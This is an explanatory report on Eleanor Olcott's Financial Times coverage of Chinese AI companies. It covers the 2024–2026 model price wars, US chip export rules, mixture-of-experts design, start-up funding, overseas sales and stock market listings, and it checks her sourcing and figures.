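# Eleanor Olcott's Financial Times reporting on Chinese AI labs, price wars and open models

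## Olcott's beat, her sources and the companies she covers

Eleanor Olcott is the Beijing-based China technology correspondent for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. Much of her reporting since 2024 covers the Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During that time, the companies cut their prices steeply, the number of start-ups in the field fell, and Chinese models that anyone can download gained users well outside China.

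Olcott studied at Cambridge and at Schwarzman College, part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. She was previously a China policy analyst at TS Lombard, a financial research firm, according to her World Economic Forum biography. The business school CKGSB says she worked from Hong Kong and Taiwan before Beijing. In 2025 she was a finalist for the Society of Publishers in Asia's young journalist award, according to its *Awards Finalists* list.

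Olcott's beat is wider than AI. Between late August and mid-November 2024, Olcott (2024) published a column on the garment workshops that supply the fashion platform Shein, an investigation into the collapse of Chinese venture capital, a report on a half-built campus of the accounting firm PwC, and two articles on AI companies. She toured eight factories for the Shein column, and for the PwC report she visited the building site and took the photographs herself. Outsiders can observe much less at an AI company, and her AI articles rely more heavily on what insiders and executives tell her.

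For the venture capital investigation, which she wrote with Wang Xueqiao, the FT spoke to 11 executives at investment firms, most of whom asked for anonymity because they had no authority to speak for their investors. The article also reported, citing the data provider IT Juzi, that founders started 51,302 companies in China in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. The FT later added a note that these figures cover a selective group of companies connected with venture capital, and changed the chart to make this clearer.

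Other FT reporters also cover Chinese AI. In July 2026, for example, Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow reported on Beijing's efforts to keep western buyers away from Chinese technology and start-ups.

### The companies

The large technology groups earn their money elsewhere, from shopping, search, games or video, and can pay for AI out of that income.

- Alibaba is China's biggest e-commerce group. Its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud develops the Qwen family of models, as BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes.
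- ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and develops the Doubao models and chatbot.
- Baidu runs China's biggest search engine and develops the Ernie models.
- Tencent runs WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion monthly users. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) judged it a step behind its rivals in AI.

The start-ups have no such business to fall back on. The press calls the leading ones the "AI tigers" and usually lists six.

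- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to the newsletter ChinAI.
- MiniMax, based in Shanghai, listed there in the same month.
- Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and models. Its Kimi K3 was prominent enough in July 2026 to prompt a paper on British AI policy, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).
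- 01.ai is the company of Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China. It used to promote models of its own and now builds AI tools for businesses on top of open models.
- Baichuan is the company of Wang Xiaochuan, who earlier ran the search engine Sogou.
- StepFun is a Shanghai company whose founder, Jiang Daxin, came from Microsoft.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models shocked Silicon Valley in January 2025, is usually not on this list. Olcott first wrote about it in summer 2024, according to the notes to an FT podcast, *The story behind DeepSeek's breakthrough*.

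### Tokens, training and open weights

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers bill for them by the million. At one dollar per million tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs the customer a tenth of a cent.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The developer runs a very large body of text through the system and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the next token well. Further training, usually much cheaper, adapts the model to particular uses. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays for pre-training once per model and for inference with every answer, so a popular chatbot can be expensive to run even if it was cheap to build.

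"Inference cost" can mean either what a developer spends on chips and electricity to run a model or what it charges customers to use it. In her October 2024 article on cheaper Chinese models, Olcott used the phrase for "the price of calling upon large language models to generate a response", which is the charge to customers. A developer willing to lose money can halve that price without reducing what it spends to run the model.

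The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so others can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the parameters private, and customers use the model over the internet, through the developer's service or a cloud company that sells access. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source". The German think tank MERICS, in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers "open weight" more accurate, and it is, since developers usually don't release the training data.

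### The limits on Nvidia chips

Pre-training and inference both run on specialised chips, and the best come from the American company Nvidia. The United States bans the sale of the most advanced ones to China. The ban affects nearly every decision a Chinese developer makes, such as how large a model to train, how to use less computing power, and whether to build a data centre at home or rent one abroad.

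In October 2024 Olcott linked Chinese developers' thrift to the chip restrictions and to their having smaller budgets than western rivals. Commentators have tended to stress the restrictions. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the restrictions may have sped up the search for leaner and more commercially sustainable approaches. That is plausible, but it is hard to rule out smaller budgets as the cause. BOFIT cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did. Given that gap, Chinese developers would probably have had to economise even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

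The rules have changed several times since. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipping the H20, a chip designed to comply with the American limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Washington later approved sales of the H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation. But in July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

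By then Beijing was holding back deliveries too. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent bring in limited numbers of H200s, case by case. Each company had permission to buy more, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

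Chinese companies can get round a ban on buying chips by renting them. They have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, as Tang (2026) describes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which are under the export ban. It does not explain what the signs are, and such a broad claim needs more support.

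On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The rule took effect three days later, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers also need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is too new to have affected any model now on the market.

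### Chinese AI teams in Silicon Valley, November 2024

Chinese AI companies were short of experienced researchers as well as chips. On 19 November 2024, Olcott reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and the food delivery company Meituan had been expanding their California offices in recent months and were trying to hire from American rivals. The article is a good example of her method because she attributes most of its claims individually.

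Her case on Alibaba is the best supported, because public job advertisements independently back up what her sources said. Three people familiar with the matter told her that the company was recruiting an AI team in Sunnyvale and had approached engineers, product managers and researchers who had worked at OpenAI and the biggest American technology groups. Alibaba had also advertised on LinkedIn for an applied scientist, a machine-learning engineer and a product marketing manager in the United States. Another person said the team would work on Accio, an AI search engine for merchants.

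Olcott also reported, citing two people, that an Alibaba recruiter had emailed technology workers in the United States saying the company planned to spin off the Californian team as a separate start-up. Even if their account is accurate, the email shows only what a recruiter told potential hires, and recruiters have an incentive to make a job sound like a stake in a new company.

ByteDance had the most established presence in California. One research team was working on AI features for TikTok, and another was helping colleagues in China and Singapore develop the Doubao model, according to "multiple people". The Californian staff reported to Zhu Wenjia, the Beijing-based head of model development, though Olcott gives no separate source for this.

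Two people said that Meituan executives had grown alarmed at falling behind in AI and had been building a team in California for some months. Most of the other details come from only one of them, who said that the chief executive, Wang Xing, had brought back his co-founder Wang Huiwen to lead a unit called GN06, that the unit was exploring menu translation and AI companions, and that some of its members split their time between Beijing and the Bay Area. Olcott credits the Chinese news site 36Kr with first reporting Wang Huiwen's role, so that detail has a second source. One former OpenAI researcher described being bombarded with messages from Chinese companies, including Meituan and Alibaba, which offered jobs and asked about the researcher's experience at OpenAI.

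For Moonshot, Olcott relied mostly on what Wu Yuxin, a co-founder, had published about himself. He listed San Francisco as his location on LinkedIn. He had worked at Meta, the self-driving car company Cruise and Google Brain, and according to his website and people familiar with the matter, he was now working on large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. His living in San Francisco does not show that Moonshot had a laboratory in California, and Olcott does not claim that it did.

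She ends with the precedent of Baidu, whose American research centre employed several hundred people at its peak in 2017, including the well-known researchers Andrew Ng and Adam Coates. Baidu cut the centre back heavily after internal conflict and worsening relations between Washington and Beijing drove leading staff away.

Nobody in the article speaks on the record under their own name, and the people Olcott names are its subjects. Alibaba, ByteDance, Meituan and Moonshot did not respond to her requests for comment. In 2024 a reader could have looked up the LinkedIn advertisements, Wu's profile and website, and the 36Kr report. Readers have to trust Olcott on the recruiter's email, the mood among Meituan's executives and the division of labour on Doubao. They also cannot tell whether the "three people" and the "two people" on Alibaba overlap. The most serious gap is that Olcott gives no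 headcount for any of the new teams and names nobody they had lured from an American laboratory. This makes the article weak evidence of how far the companies succeeded in recruiting in California, though it is good evidence that they were trying.

Olcott wrote that nothing in US law then prevented the American subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies from using high-end chips in data centres on American soil, although the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers verify and report who was training models on their machines. The rule of November 2026 still seems to allow this. Its stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres "in third countries". Because Alibaba's Californian subsidiary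 has a Chinese ultimate parent, a data centre in Malaysia that provides it with significant computing would now need a licence for its chips, but one in Virginia apparently would not.

### Reporting and opinion

The judgments in her news reports generally come from the people she quotes. The headline of the venture capital investigation describes China's leaders as "throttling" the private sector, a word taken from Desmond Shum, a former property developer and critic of the Communist party. Like any reporter, she still shapes the story by choosing whom to quote.

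Olcott gives her own opinions mainly in occasional columns and on social media. Her Shein column, which the FT labels as opinion, is written in the first person and argues that the clothes are cheap despite Chinese labour costs, and that the automated factories Beijing talks about feel "like a pipe dream" in the workshops she saw. She also interprets events on FT podcasts such as *Tech in 2025*, where she discussed whether DeepSeek's success meant China was catching up.

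Olcott does not appear to have stated a position on AI safety. She came closest in a question to Kai-Fu Lee in an FT interview in early 2026. Many people treat America's lead in AI as a strategic advantage, she said, but "I think there's a world in which" China's lag comes to look like the advantage, because Beijing can watch the economic and social disruption in the west and choose differently. She was raising a possibility to draw Lee out. Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, replied that a future bad outcome from AI would almost certainly come from an American company, since the Americans move fast and have the more dangerous technology. Olcott did not endorse his view.

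## The price war and the October 2024 report on cheaper models

Lee was also the main source for Olcott's 19 October 2024 article on why Chinese models were so cheap. DeepSeek had started the price war on 6 May by offering its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million output tokens (the text the model writes back). Zhipu followed within days, and then the large groups joined.

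| May 2024 | Model | Yuan per million tokens | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek V2 | 1 input, 2 output | $0.14, $0.28 |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 1, down from 5 | $0.14 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.8 | $0.11 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 0.5 input, down from 20 | $0.07 |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | free | free |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark | 21 input | $2.92 |

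ByteDance quoted a price of 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens and claimed that this was 99% below the industry average for business customers, according to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024). The price was 20% lower than what DeepSeek and Zhipu already charged for input. Alibaba cut prices by up to 97% on some Qwen models, which let a customer submit two million tokens for 1 yuan, TechNode reported. Baidu made two of its lighter models free a few hours later. The speech-recognition company iFlytek also announced a cut, but its new price was still 26 times ByteDance's.

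Alibaba's engineers cannot have made Qwen-Long forty times cheaper to run in the six days after ByteDance's announcement. Either Alibaba had been charging far more than the model cost to run, or it was now charging less than that, and outsiders could not tell which. Baidu was certainly giving away computing it had to pay for. The big groups had a reason to do this because they also sell cloud services, and a business that comes for a free model may stay and pay for storage and computing. Lim noted that Alibaba and Tencent were fighting a separate price war over cloud services at the time.

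### Olcott's article of 19 October 2024

Olcott, with additional reporting by Cristina Criddle, gave different explanations for the start-ups and the big groups. Start-ups such as 01.ai and DeepSeek had trained on smaller data sets and hired skilled engineers cheaply. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had fought a price war and cut their charges by more than 90%. The headline and the line beneath it blurred this distinction by listing Alibaba and ByteDance beside 01.ai as companies that had "cut 'inference' costs". The article does not explain how Alibaba or ByteDance made their models cheaper to run, so for the big groups it is evidence only of lower prices.

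Her main example was Yi-Lightning, which 01.ai had launched that week at 14 cents per million tokens, compared with $4.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Processing a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million English words, would cost a company about $110 at ByteDance's May price, $140 with Yi-Lightning and $4,400 with GPT-4o. The ByteDance cost could be higher, because Lim does not say whether the price of 0.0008 yuan covered output, for which developers usually charge more.

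Olcott also gave a price of 26 cents for "OpenAI's smaller model GPT o1-mini", which is almost certainly the price of a different model, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. The testing company Artificial Analysis used to combine such pairs into one figure by assuming three input tokens for every output token, as its *Benchmarking Methodology* explains. That formula gives 26.25 cents for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, priced at $2.50 and $10 in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, it gives $4.375, which rounds to the FT's $4.40. o1-mini cost $3 and $12, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so its combined price would be $5.25, about 20 times the published figure.

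The slip barely weakens the argument. GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's cheap general-purpose model, so it was the natural rival to Yi-Lightning, which cost about half as much. But a reader who believed the label would have thought OpenAI was charging pennies for a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers.

Yi-Lightning's ranking needs less correction. It came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Olcott reported that 01.ai was joint third among companies, while 01.ai's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) ranks the model sixth, tied with Grok-2 from Elon Musk's xAI. Both are right, because OpenAI and Google had several models above Yi-Lightning but each counts only once in a ranking of companies. 01.ai acknowledges in the report a "notable disparity" between these votes and the model's results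 on academic tests, which it attributes to having optimised for practical use. Lee boasted at the launch that 01.ai was only five months behind OpenAI, based on the votes and on Yi-Lightning beating the May version of GPT-4o.

### What Yi-Lightning cost to build and run

Unlike the big groups, 01.ai made a specific claim about its margin. Lee said the company would not sell at a loss and had set its price of 0.99 yuan, or 14 cents, by adding a small profit to its costs, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* gives the running cost as 10 cents per million tokens. If both figures are right, 01.ai's margin was 4 cents per million tokens. Both figures come from the company, and no outsider has published a check on them, but Olcott's article needed evidence of this kind and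 did not have it.

Lee told Olcott that pre-training had cost $3mn. At a margin of 4 cents per million tokens, 01.ai would have had to sell 75 trillion tokens to earn that back, not counting salaries.

The $3mn figure is credible if it covers only the final training run. Lee told TMTPost that the run had used 2,000 specialised chips for a month and a half. That is about 2.2 million chip-hours at roughly $1.40 each, which was low for renting a good Nvidia chip in 2024 but not absurd. Tom's Hardware objected that the numbers "do not add up", because 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 apiece would cost $6mn. The correct total is $60mn, and Tom's Hardware also confused buying the chips with using them for six weeks. A better objection is that $3mn leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, data collection and the researchers' pay. Olcott called it a small fraction of what companies like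 OpenAI cited for their large models, but the comparison is fair only if their figures leave out the same things.

Lee told Olcott that labelling and ranking data involved "a lot of thankless gruntwork", for which China had plenty of inexpensive talent. He also said that 01.ai scanned books and collected articles from WeChat that are not on the open web. Cheap engineers and extra data can make a model cheaper to develop, or better for the same money, but they do not change how much computing each answer takes.

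The claim about smaller data sets is hard to check. 01.ai's researchers report that training on "a smaller volume of high-quality domain-specific data" improved some abilities. But their account of pre-training doesn't state how many tokens they used, so readers can't tell how small the data set was.

Lee is the only person Olcott quotes, and she spoke to him in the week he was promoting a product. He wanted developers to see 01.ai as a company that could build well on little money and would keep doing so. At the launch he promised that the company would never abandon pre-training, but he later told KrASIA, in *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, that a start-up could not survive by buying more chips to train large models.

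### How mixture of experts works

The article's technical explanation is its weakest passage. Olcott wrote that 01.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and StepFun had adopted a "model-of-expert" approach, which "combines many neural networks trained on industry-specific data". The usual name is mixture of experts. Her description suggests separate models trained on different industries, such as finance and medicine, but Yi-Lightning is a single model, and 01.ai trained all of it together on web pages, books, academic papers and computer code.

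A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. In an ordinary "dense" model, each layer contains a large block of parameters that processes every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers replace that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and add a small component called a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Each such layer has its own router and experts, so neighbouring words may take quite different routes through the model. The experts' specialisms develop during training rather than being assigned by industry, and they need not match any subject a human would recognise.

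Mixture-of-experts models save computing by leaving most of their experts idle for each token. DeepSeek's V2 uses only 21bn of its 236bn parameters per token, so it does roughly a tenth of the computing of a dense model of the same size. It does not save memory in the same way, because the router may send a token to any of the experts and the developer has to keep them all loaded.

Olcott was right that this design is harder to train. A router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. The standard remedy, which *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* sets out, is a penalty during training. Engineers multiply each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router gave it, add up the results, and multiply the total by the number of experts. With four experts and an even split, this gives 4 × (4 × ¼ ×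 ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, it gives 4. Training favours lower values, which pushes the router to spread tokens more evenly. 01.ai found the rule too strict for individual experts and applied it mainly to groups of them.

01.ai also saved money by reducing the memory its model needed, which Olcott's article covers only vaguely with the phrase "optimising their hardware". While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and in a long conversation these take up a lot of a chip's memory. 01.ai limited three out of every four layers to using only recent tokens, and had some of the remaining layers share their stored results. 01.ai says this cut the memory needed by up to 82.8%. A chip with more free memory can serve more customers at once, which makes each answer cheaper to produce. This supports the claim that costs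 had fallen much better than a list of prices does.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, its reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 at the end of that month, and its price page later listed o1-mini at the same price, down from $12. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek, though it had announced o3-mini before R1 came out.

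*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of prices from April 2024 onwards, found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen. It also found that for users who wanted the best results, larger models and longer reasoning had offset the saving and sometimes increased their bills.

Around the lunar new year in 2026, Alibaba pledged Rmb3bn ($431mn) to subsidise purchases through its Qwen app, according to the Financial Times article *China's AI labs unleash new models and bubble tea*, which has no confirmed Olcott byline. The pledge would have paid for about 140 pre-training runs at the cost Lee quoted for Yi-Lightning. Users claimed so many free bubble teas that they overwhelmed many of the participating shops. Tencent and Baidu also offered freebies.

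Meanwhile, developers were starting to pay more. *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026) reports that Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter and that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also raised theirs. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called this expensive "by Chinese standards", since DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents.

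The table shows what a billion tokens cost in the summer of 2026, assuming three input tokens for every output token, the ratio the FT appears to have used in 2024. Most of the 2026 prices come from a comparison by Forkast.

| Model | Input, $ per million | Output, $ per million | Bill for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (October 2024) | 2.50 | 10 | $4,375 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | 1 | 6 | $2,250 |
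| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | $450 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.435 | 0.87 | $544 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 10 | $4,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 15 | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | $10,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 50 | $20,000 |

Kimi K3 is a far better model than GPT-4o was, but it costs more per token. In 2024 Lee said that China's strength was to "build cheap". By July 2026 one of China's leading start-ups was charging more than Anthropic did for its mid-range Sonnet 5.

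The big price cuts that summer came from the United States. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, three weeks after launching it. It also cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% but not that of the flagship, Sol, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency, but the saving it reported in the cost of serving customers was 20%, as the investment firm Contrary Research noted in *The Frontier AI Price Wars Continue*. If Luna's costs fell by that much, OpenAI was now selling it at a loss unless the old price had been at least four times what the model cost to run. Alibaba's price cut of May 2024 raised the same question, with slightly less information available to answer it.

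Two weeks later the Financial Times described a price war in which American companies were fighting to keep customers from switching to Chinese rivals. Olcott's byline is not confirmed for this article either. The opening, which appeared in Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), pairs Luna's price cut with Anthropic's launch of Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. But Anthropic was offering a better model at the old price. Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens, the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). Anthropic also dropped a plan to raise Sonnet 5's prices to $3 and $15 in September, which would have matched Kimi K3's.

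The FT had stronger evidence later in the article, judging by *中国AI把价格打下来* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha. Silicon Data's index showed that what customers paid for the main American models had fallen by nearly a quarter since mid-July. DoorDash and Airbnb said they were using Chinese models to control costs. The FT also cited Artificial Analysis on the cost of completing a task, which is a better measure than the price per token because some models use many more tokens than others. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 cost about the same per task, although Opus 5's price per token is two-thirds higher. Luna, even after its price cut, cost nearly twice as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which performed about as well.

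DeepSeek was by then struggling to sustain its own prices. The V4 Pro price in the table included a standing 75% promotional discount, and on 6 August the company warned developers of a "significant" increase. Lv explains that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use a hundred times as much computing as a chat, and argues that heavier use had begun to increase DeepSeek's losses. That would be true only if DeepSeek was charging less than its running costs. Lv provides no financial accounts to prove this, and a company short of chips might also raise prices to reduce demand.

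Competition from China was probably not the only reason for the American price cuts. Google, Meta and xAI were also selling cheap models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same business customers ahead of their stock market listings. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. *AI价格战升温* (ifeng Tech, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, on what some 120,000 businesses spent on the two companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September.

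## Funding, overseas sales and the shrinking group of start-ups

Even before the price war cut what customers paid them, the start-ups relied mainly on investors' money. In May 2024 the Financial Times' *Four start-ups lead China's race to match OpenAI's ChatGPT* reported who was funding four companies that investors had valued at $1.2bn or more in the previous three months. Olcott's byline is not confirmed for this article, which The Irish Times also published.

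| Start-up | Valuation | Latest round | Backers include | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $2.5bn | March, amount undisclosed | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi, National Social Security Fund | over 800 |
| Moonshot | $2.5bn | $1bn, February | Alibaba, Meituan, Xiaohongshu, HongShan | about 200 |
| MiniMax | $2.5bn | $600mn, March | Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan, Hillhouse | not given |
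| 01.ai | $1.2bn | recent, amount undisclosed | Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Sinovation Ventures | 200 |

Moonshot and MiniMax had announced their funding rounds. The figure for Zhipu's valuation came from two of its investors, who benefit from a high valuation, and the figure for 01.ai's came from one person with direct knowledge of the deal.

The data provider IT Juzi counted 262 start-ups trying to build Chinese alternatives to ChatGPT and similar products. Chinese generative AI start-ups disclosed Rmb14.3bn ($2bn) of fundraising in the first four months of the year. If that total includes the Moonshot and MiniMax rounds in full, those two companies raised four-fifths of the money and the other 260 shared about $400mn. The actual split may have been more even, because many start-ups kept their rounds secret from competitors.

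Alibaba had invested in all four. The FT compared this to Microsoft's bet on OpenAI, but the four start-ups competed with each other and with Alibaba's own Qwen models. Later that month Alibaba cut Qwen's prices, which squeezed the revenue of start-ups it partly owned. Backing start-ups while competing with them on price makes more sense for a cloud company than for an ordinary investor. Start-ups have to rent chips and Alibaba rents them out, so some of the money it invested may have come back as cloud revenue.

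One AI investor told the FT that foreign investors were "largely sitting this out", although global technology funds had backed the previous generation of Chinese AI companies, such as SenseTime and Megvii. Lower salaries partly offset the lack of foreign money. A new computer science PhD could expect $80,000 to $240,000 a year at a large Chinese start-up, about a quarter of the going rate in Silicon Valley.

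### Raising money in a slump

Most other Chinese start-ups were finding it much harder to raise money. For their September 2024 investigation, Olcott and Wang Xueqiao visited BioBay, a state-run science park in Suzhou, where scores of tenants had moved out or closed. Dealers had left their business cards around the building, offering to buy computers and lab equipment cheaply and resell them in Malaysia or Indonesia.

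The article reports that the number of new start-ups fell by 98% between 2018 and 2023, which probably overstates the decline even among the venture-related companies that IT Juzi counted. Such a database may not list a company until it raises money, and companies founded in 2023 had had little time to do that.

The article is stronger on investors' demands. Many start-ups had promised to buy back investors' shares if the company did not list or find a buyer by a certain date. Investors rarely enforced these promises while gains from their successful investments more than covered their losses, but by 2024 they were going to court. Shenzhen Capital Group, a leading state-owned investor, had filed 41 lawsuits since 2023, most against companies that had missed a listing deadline and not repurchased the shares.

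The terms were harsher still for new start-ups. Two executives said founders now had to accept personal liability for the buy-back. This in effect makes the investment a personal loan to the founder. One of the executives required founders "to put their house and car on the line", and that executive's fund had turned away a profitable, growing company because its founder refused.

Both executives worked at funds that raise most of their money from local governments, so other investors may have been more lenient. But state money dominated the market. Three executives separately gave a rough estimate of 80% for its share. Some state investors also wanted fund managers to guarantee returns of 6% to 8% a year, which is difficult in a business where most investments fail and one or two big successes have to make up for the losses.

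Olcott and Wang wrote that humanoid robots and electric flying vehicles still attracted interest. They did not discuss generative AI, an important exception to the slump they described.

AI start-ups did better largely because they could raise money from Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, which had commercial reasons to want a stake in AI. Venture funds and state-backed investors also invested, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'*. In March 2025 Zhipu announced it had raised 1bn yuan ($140mn), some of it from the city government of Hangzhou, where it had set up a subsidiary. The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* reports that a company owned by Shanghai's government had invested in StepFun, which is based in the city. For a city government, attracting an AI company may be worth more than the financial return. None of these articles reports whether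 the AI founders had to pledge their own homes.

### Selling abroad

Revenue at home was growing slowly, so several companies looked for customers overseas. In October 2024 Olcott reported that MiniMax, ByteDance and 01.ai had launched AI products abroad, particularly in the United States. Techmeme's *MiniMax, ByteDance, and 01.ai are among a group of Chinese AI companies* confirms her byline.

MiniMax's main product was Talkie, an app in which users chat with invented characters. Such apps suited a company with few chips because, as the FT had explained in May, a character chatbot needs less reasoning ability and less training data than an office assistant. Talkie became very popular with American teenagers, according to TrendForce's *Despite Geopolitical Tensions, China's AI Startups Break into the U.S* (2024). ByteDance's photo editor Hypic and a homework assistant from the education company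 Zuoyebang had both reached the top 20 for downloads. The companies also had to keep servers outside China in case Washington treated them as it was threatening to treat TikTok.

TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, adds that MiniMax was aiming for sales of $70mn in 2024. MiniMax's revenue that year was $30.5mn, less than half the target, according to its IPO prospectus, which TMTPost's *China's MiniMax Poised for One of World's Fastest AI IPOs* (2025) summarises.

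The two numbers may measure different things. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025) describes $70mn as MiniMax's recurring revenue, which companies usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's subscription income by 12. A fast-growing company can therefore end the year at an annual rate of $70mn having earned much less than that during the year. MiniMax's revenue of $79mn in 2025 fits this explanation.

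Olcott was right about the shift towards overseas sales. MiniMax made 70% of its 2025 revenue overseas, as Fortune reported. At Moonshot, overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue in February 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

### Four changes of plan after DeepSeek

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the other start-ups had to choose between competing with its models and using them. In March the FT reported what four of them had decided. Olcott's byline is not confirmed for this article either. Its main points appear in News Minimalist's *Chinese AI start-ups are reshaping business strategies*.

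01.ai, which had given up pre-training because of the rising cost, chose to build its tools for businesses on DeepSeek's models. The Korea Times reports that earlier that year the start-up had set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud, and that several of its employees had moved there. Alibaba, which thus took on some of 01.ai's staff, had already invested in the company.

Baichuan had tried various chatbots and now concentrated on healthcare, where it was developing AI to help doctors with diagnosis. It confirmed to the South China Morning Post that it had laid off the team that sold to financial companies, describing the cut as "optimizing and adjusting the financial business". Co-founder Hong Tao had left in December 2024, and another co-founder, Xie Jian, was also leaving, according to AI Proem's *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore*.

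Moonshot was short of cash and cut its marketing, but put more effort into training models. At first this did not help its chatbot, Kimi. According to Sacra, Kimi's monthly users fell from more than 20 million to about nine million by the end of 2025, as DeepSeek drew them away. Moonshot recovered in 2026, with better models and customers outside China.

Zhipu ran several businesses at once. It was spending heavily to build up sales to companies and wanted a stock market listing to fund this. The FT reported growing concern about whether it could sustain its losses. Liu and Osawa reported in *Chinese AI Developer Zhipu's First Half Revenue Grew Fourfold* that, according to chief executive Zhang Peng, revenue had grown as much as fourfold in the first half of 2025. The listing documents later supported this, with revenue of $27.2mn for the half-year, up from $6.4mn. They also showed that the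 operating loss had nearly doubled to $271.1mn, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026). Zhipu had offered 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each to raise about $560mn. MiniMax listed later that week.

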